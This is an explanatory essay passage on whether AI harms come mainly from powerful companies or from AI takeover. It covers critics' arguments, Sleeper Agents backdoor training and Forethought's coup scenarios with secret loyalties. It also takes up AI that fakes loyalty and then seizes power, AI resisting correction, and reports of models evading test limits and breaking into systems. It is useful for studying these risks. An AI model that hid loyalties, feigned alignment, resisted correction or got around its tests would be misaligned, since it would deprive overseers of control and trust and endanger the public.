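The AI Now Institute faced a similar objection in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's latest model with a fraction of the computing power. It replied that when a resource becomes cheaper, people often use so much more of it that total spending rises, an effect called the Jevons paradox. Cloud companies would then profit from cheaper AI. On the day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

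This prediction has held up well so far, since cloud spending grew 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while AI kept getting cheaper. But AI Now also argued that the same companies would win if computing power stayed scarce, so falling prices can't count against its theory. Evidence against it could come from these companies losing a large share of the market, which has not happened.

David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a more general reply in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They looked separately at the models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power that go into AI. People can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but they still need chips to run it, and far more chips, data and paid labor to make a competitor. The two dominant software frameworks came from Meta and Google. Widder, Whittaker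 and Myers West concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that companies often use talk of openness to entrench it.

This is hard to deny about building models, but most organizations only want to use one. For them, an open-weight model removes several of the dangers Whittaker describes, because nobody else can see their data, raise the price or cut them off. They still can't control whether the next model will be open. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open-weight models, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights.

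### Does an AI act for whoever owns it?

To conclude from concentrated ownership that human power is AI's main danger, the critics must also assume that an AI acts for whoever owns it. That assumption is reasonable for ImmigrationOS, but AI safety researchers doubt that it will stay true of much more capable systems. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that aligning AI with its designers' goals looks like a hard technical problem, that many organizations might build powerful AI anyway, and that an AI with almost any goal would gain by disempowering people, including its owners.

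In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a company could train its own model to be safe and still be wrong about what the model would do. It does not show that models develop hidden goals on their own, because the researchers planted the behavior on purpose.

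The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even if every AI obeyed its owner, civilization might still head toward "outcomes that no one wants", such as growth for its own sake. If each company has to hand more decisions to AI or lose to a rival that does, no owner has chosen the result and none can stop it alone. In that case, breaking up the largest companies could make things worse by adding more rivals.

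### AI-enabled coups

Some AI safety researchers fear powerful people as much as the critics do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Forethought is a research organization that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. It expects the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and it describes three ways in which AI could help them:

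- **Loyal workers.** AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials on whom dictators depend, and answer to one leader.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could order its AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them were running military robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves an AI that was better than any human expert at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

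People could begin to concentrate power through AI without breaking the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers argue that ethical limits beyond the law would hurt productivity, so the company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction. An instruction to plant a secret loyalty might not be illegal, so the AI would comply.

All this is argument and scenario, and it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts. Forethought was writing about systems far beyond those of April 2025. Whittaker is more concerned with power that companies already hold, usually legally. But if Forethought is right, the remedy she favors most, workers refusing to do the work, will stop being effective, because a government or company with enough AI workers could ignore a strike.

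Forethought's argument does not require successful alignment either. If a would-be dictator used AI that only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power for itself.

### Would a human dictator be better than an AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that a human seizing total power would be worse than an AI doing so. He argues that evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers train AI to be helpful and kind, and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He also thinks the sort of human who seizes total power is probably much worse than average, and more likely than an AI to torture people out of sadism or revenge.

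He also gives reasons to doubt this. If an AI seized power, part of its training must have failed, and its values might be stranger than any human's. Developers may also eventually train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, with less training in kindness. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the forum had earlier considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

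Davidson's evidence that today's models are kind is weaker than it looks. As he says himself, developers reward models for appearing nice, and a model that only appeared nice would have earned the same rewards.

The ranking affects what people should do now. Suppose that a human dictatorship would destroy 10% of the value of the future, and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is *p*, carrying on as we are would lose *p* × 100% of that value on average, while a dictatorship would lose 10%. A commenter on LessWrong's *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a dictatorship would then be better whenever *p* was above 10%, provided that the dictator ended the race that made AI takeover likely.

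Another commenter pointed out the weak point in this argument, which is that attempting a coup with AI would itself make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power, and they couldn't use many people to keep it in check because most people would oppose the coup. The 10% figure is also invented for the sake of argument, and it doesn't show who would suffer under the dictator, which is the first thing Gebru or Whittaker would ask.

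### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

Many precautions work against both dangers. Auditors who search a model's code, training data and inner workings for hidden goals could find a loyalty that an executive planted or a goal that arose by accident. Companies can also reduce both dangers by logging how their staff use AI, disclosing what their models can do, protecting whistleblowers and securing their systems against their own executives. The critics' campaigns could help too. AI Now Institute points out that local activists in the Netherlands and Chile got data center construction paused. The institute supports such campaigns to curb the companies, but fewer data centers would also slow the race to superintelligence.

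Other remedies conflict with each other. Forethought wants AI to refuse to help its developers seize power. Commenters on *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that to do this, a sufficiently capable AI would need values that it defended against those developers. If those values were wrong, the AI might also resist correction. An AI that always accepts correction is safer in that respect, but it will also obey a dictator.

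Sharing AI widely makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but it also gives more people the means to do harm, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Forethought would therefore share different abilities with different people. It would usually make AI for planning and strategy public, give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and keep military AI under the supervision of several government bodies.

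The sharpest conflict is over whether a country should combine its leading AI projects into one. A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, so it could spend more time on safety, and it would be easier to guard against theft. But its leaders would have no competitor of similar ability to expose them. If they planted secret loyalties in their AI, those loyalties would be present in every government department and military unit that used it. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

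The same problem arises with less drastic kinds of central control. A government that can make a company withdraw a model within days could use that power to stop a dangerous AI, or to punish a company for refusing to help the government. Outsiders need to know the government's reasons to tell which it is doing. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

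## Experiments and counts on whether takeover warnings distract

Rules meant to prevent an AI takeover can also suit the companies and governments that write them. The critics have suspected this since 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. That March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed a letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May, more than 350 people signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

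Whittaker had already told Fast Company that the fear reminded her of children telling ghost stories until everybody is terrified and finds them hard to disbelieve. By June she was describing a tactic rather than a kind of trance, saying that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" served to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. She also mocked the May statement as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*.

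The argument intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that people who talk this way are asking us to ignore data centers and AI weapons. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought such talk hid a deadlier problem, which is that the regulators who should protect the public no longer function. Gebru made her charge of regulatory capture on October 1, two days after the largest AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

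These critics claim that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms, that money and legislation go to hypothetical dangers instead of actual ones, and that companies spread fear to win investment and favorable rules. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For instance, a company could try to distract the public and fail.

### What people fear after reading the headlines

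In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

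Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, with each group reading about one topic. The rest read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the subject of the news would differ between groups. Across the three experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

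The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in February and by 0.12 in June, though the June increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

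One result supports the critics. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger June experiment found a small, insignificant rise, so the drop in May was probably due to chance. But nobody in the June sample was British, so the June experiment can't rule out a drop among Britons.

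By 2024 everyone in these experiments, including those given nothing to read, had lived through a year of extinction headlines, so Hoes and Gilardi measured only the effect of five more. Participants could also rate two dangers highly, while an editor with one front page or a senator with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, which set agendas, hand out funding and decide what to regulate.

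Warnings about extinction may hold the public's attention poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want the public to push for AI regulation and report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. If those campaigns could not mobilize people against a takeover, they probably did not draw many away from other causes.

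The midterm elections two months after Coxon's resignation are a rougher check. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that people blamed on data centers. Voters were therefore hearing a lot about the issues Lennard feared they would ignore.

### Money, research and laws

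It is harder to find out whether the warnings diverted resources, because nobody can observe what funders and legislators would have done without them. Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned toward the safety side collected what evidence there was:

- **Policy.** President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI summit the next month was more lopsided, with three of its four roundtables on risk devoted to subjects related to existential risk.
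- **Searches.** Google searches for Gebru, Whittaker, Bender and other critics were mostly as common after the warnings as before, or more so. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were close to zero.
- **Followers.** Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. News about extinction gives reporters a reason to call people who think it is nonsense.
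- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation had also given DAIR $1 million for two years in 2021, but the list showed no renewal.
- **Environmentalism.** People who care about habitat loss do sometimes grumble that climate change gets all the attention, so the comparison gives some support to the critics.

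Each of these is weak evidence, and most of it covers only a few months. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a longer period, counting papers accepted at the conferences it studied over six years. AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. The number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Ethics therefore did not lose share as safety grew, although it might have grown more if safety research had not expanded.

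But *Whose Safety?* also reports findings that support Gebru's complaint. Papers on racial harm rose from 17 to 69 but remained a small, steady share of ethics research. At the four machine learning conferences that publish most safety research, only 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics were about racial harm. If the warnings did create new interest in AI's dangers, little of it went to racial harm, the subject that made Gebru well known.

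AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that both fields nevertheless share concerns about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce and inadequate governance. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in Vox in 2022 that in some ways alignment is the problem of AI bias on a much larger scale, because in both cases we give decisions to systems we don't fully understand. A tool that shows why a model turned down a loan application might also help show whether a model is deceiving its developers.

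The critics' best evidence about resources is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), a history of how the field grew. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and then realizes that the same community is shaping what journalists and officials think about AI. In 2022 the field received a lot of money from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

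This helps explain why governments turned to a small community for advice. It does not show that AI ethics lost funding as a result, since Bankman-Fried probably wouldn't have given his money to DAIR instead. But a minister who spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on welfare algorithms, and nobody seems to have measured how much of officials' time has been diverted this way.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

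Richard Seymour made the commercial argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were "amping up this rhetoric" before selling shares to the public and while seeking defense contracts. She also said they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. This explanation is very hard to test because it can account for both a stock market listing and the lack of one.

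*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the order of events, offering the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investment, which made more people worry about extinction. Companies talk about present harms too, because those harms affect their brands. OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say about the company covered every kind of harm, which is odd if the company wanted to publicize the risk of extinction.

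The sales theory also fits some speakers much better than others. Altman was running an AI company when he signed the 2023 statement, and he could have been both sincere and aware that the warning made his product sound impressive. The theory fits Hinton and Coxon less well because they quit, and Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a skeptic, defended Coxon against some of the attacks that followed. He pointed out that Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, and could presumably testify to what people there believe. Marcus still thought the prediction absurd and blamed the constant focus on doomsday for making things worse.

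### Who wanted the rules

Motives are harder to establish than who asked for a rule, who fought it and who has to comply, which anyone can look up. The White House accord fits Gebru's description well. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX promised internal controls, audits and supervision by their boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to be lenient with it.

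It is less clear that fear produced the accord. Six days earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. But at the signing Trump talked about brilliant people, an amazing industry and America's lead, according to the transcript in Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. The accord also left the companies subject to existing law, though Gebru says they want to be freed from it. Two weeks later the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The accord is only a promise so far, but the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

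State laws are a better test, because they are binding and grew partly out of fears of catastrophe. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law will require independent audits of large developers from 2028.

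These laws exempt small developers, which is evidence against the idea that the biggest companies wrote them to keep out competitors. Much of the industry also fought state regulation. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, investors in AI companies funded a campaign of more than $10 million against him. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) told members of Congress that they were under pressure to override state AI laws and grant developers broad immunity. Those pushing for this invoked "innovation" rather than the risk of extinction. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order threatening states over their AI safety laws. An opinion piece in Common Dreams called the order a giveaway to the industry.

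The companies did not all behave alike. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required things it was already doing. That leaves room for a weaker version of the capture charge, that a company can support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a harsh one. New York's law is mild in at least one respect, since the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

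Whittaker told Context in June 2023 that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk building power and making demands. She favored privacy laws and labor organizing rather than a licensing scheme or a pause. The state safety laws do not prevent this, but they do little to bring it about.

### Faulty systems and capable ones

The distraction claim depends on the assumption that a takeover is not a serious possibility. Gebru thinks it is not, mainly because, as she told Democracy Now!, the companies are selling "faulty, unreliable systems". She also told Satyanarayana that the field neglects basic practices such as not testing a model on its training data, on which it will score misleadingly well.

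That objection is sound for many test scores, but it doesn't apply to the AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that OpenAI released in November 2026. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization. A program that checks proofs line by line accepted the disproof. No model could have memorized the answer, because nobody had solved the problem before.

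The same month, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The redaction is a good example of the corporate control that Gebru criticizes, but it does not make the models less capable.

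Great ability alone does not make a takeover likely, because an AI would also need to pursue something its developers did not want and get past their safeguards. We can learn nothing about the first condition from a proof in optimization, and very little about the second. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, unlike running a society.

But a capable system isn't safe just because it has faults. The AI researcher David Krueger told Democracy Now! that companies have reported models getting around the limits of their tests and breaking into other systems. He said we should expect this because we understand little about AI and have only primitive ways to control it. Gebru could call such a model unreliable and Krueger would agree, but they disagree about what happens when an unreliable system becomes very good at getting things done.

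In 2023 Whittaker gave a different reason for calm, that we can still unplug the servers. But by her own account a handful of corporations own the servers, so most of us can't unplug them. Those corporations would have to notice that something was wrong and then switch off their source of income, perhaps while their rivals kept theirs running.

None of this makes a takeover probable, but *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that it doesn't have to be probable to deserve attention. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Such estimates are little more than educated guesses, but someone who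 accepts even a 1% chance has good reason to want some officials working on the risk.
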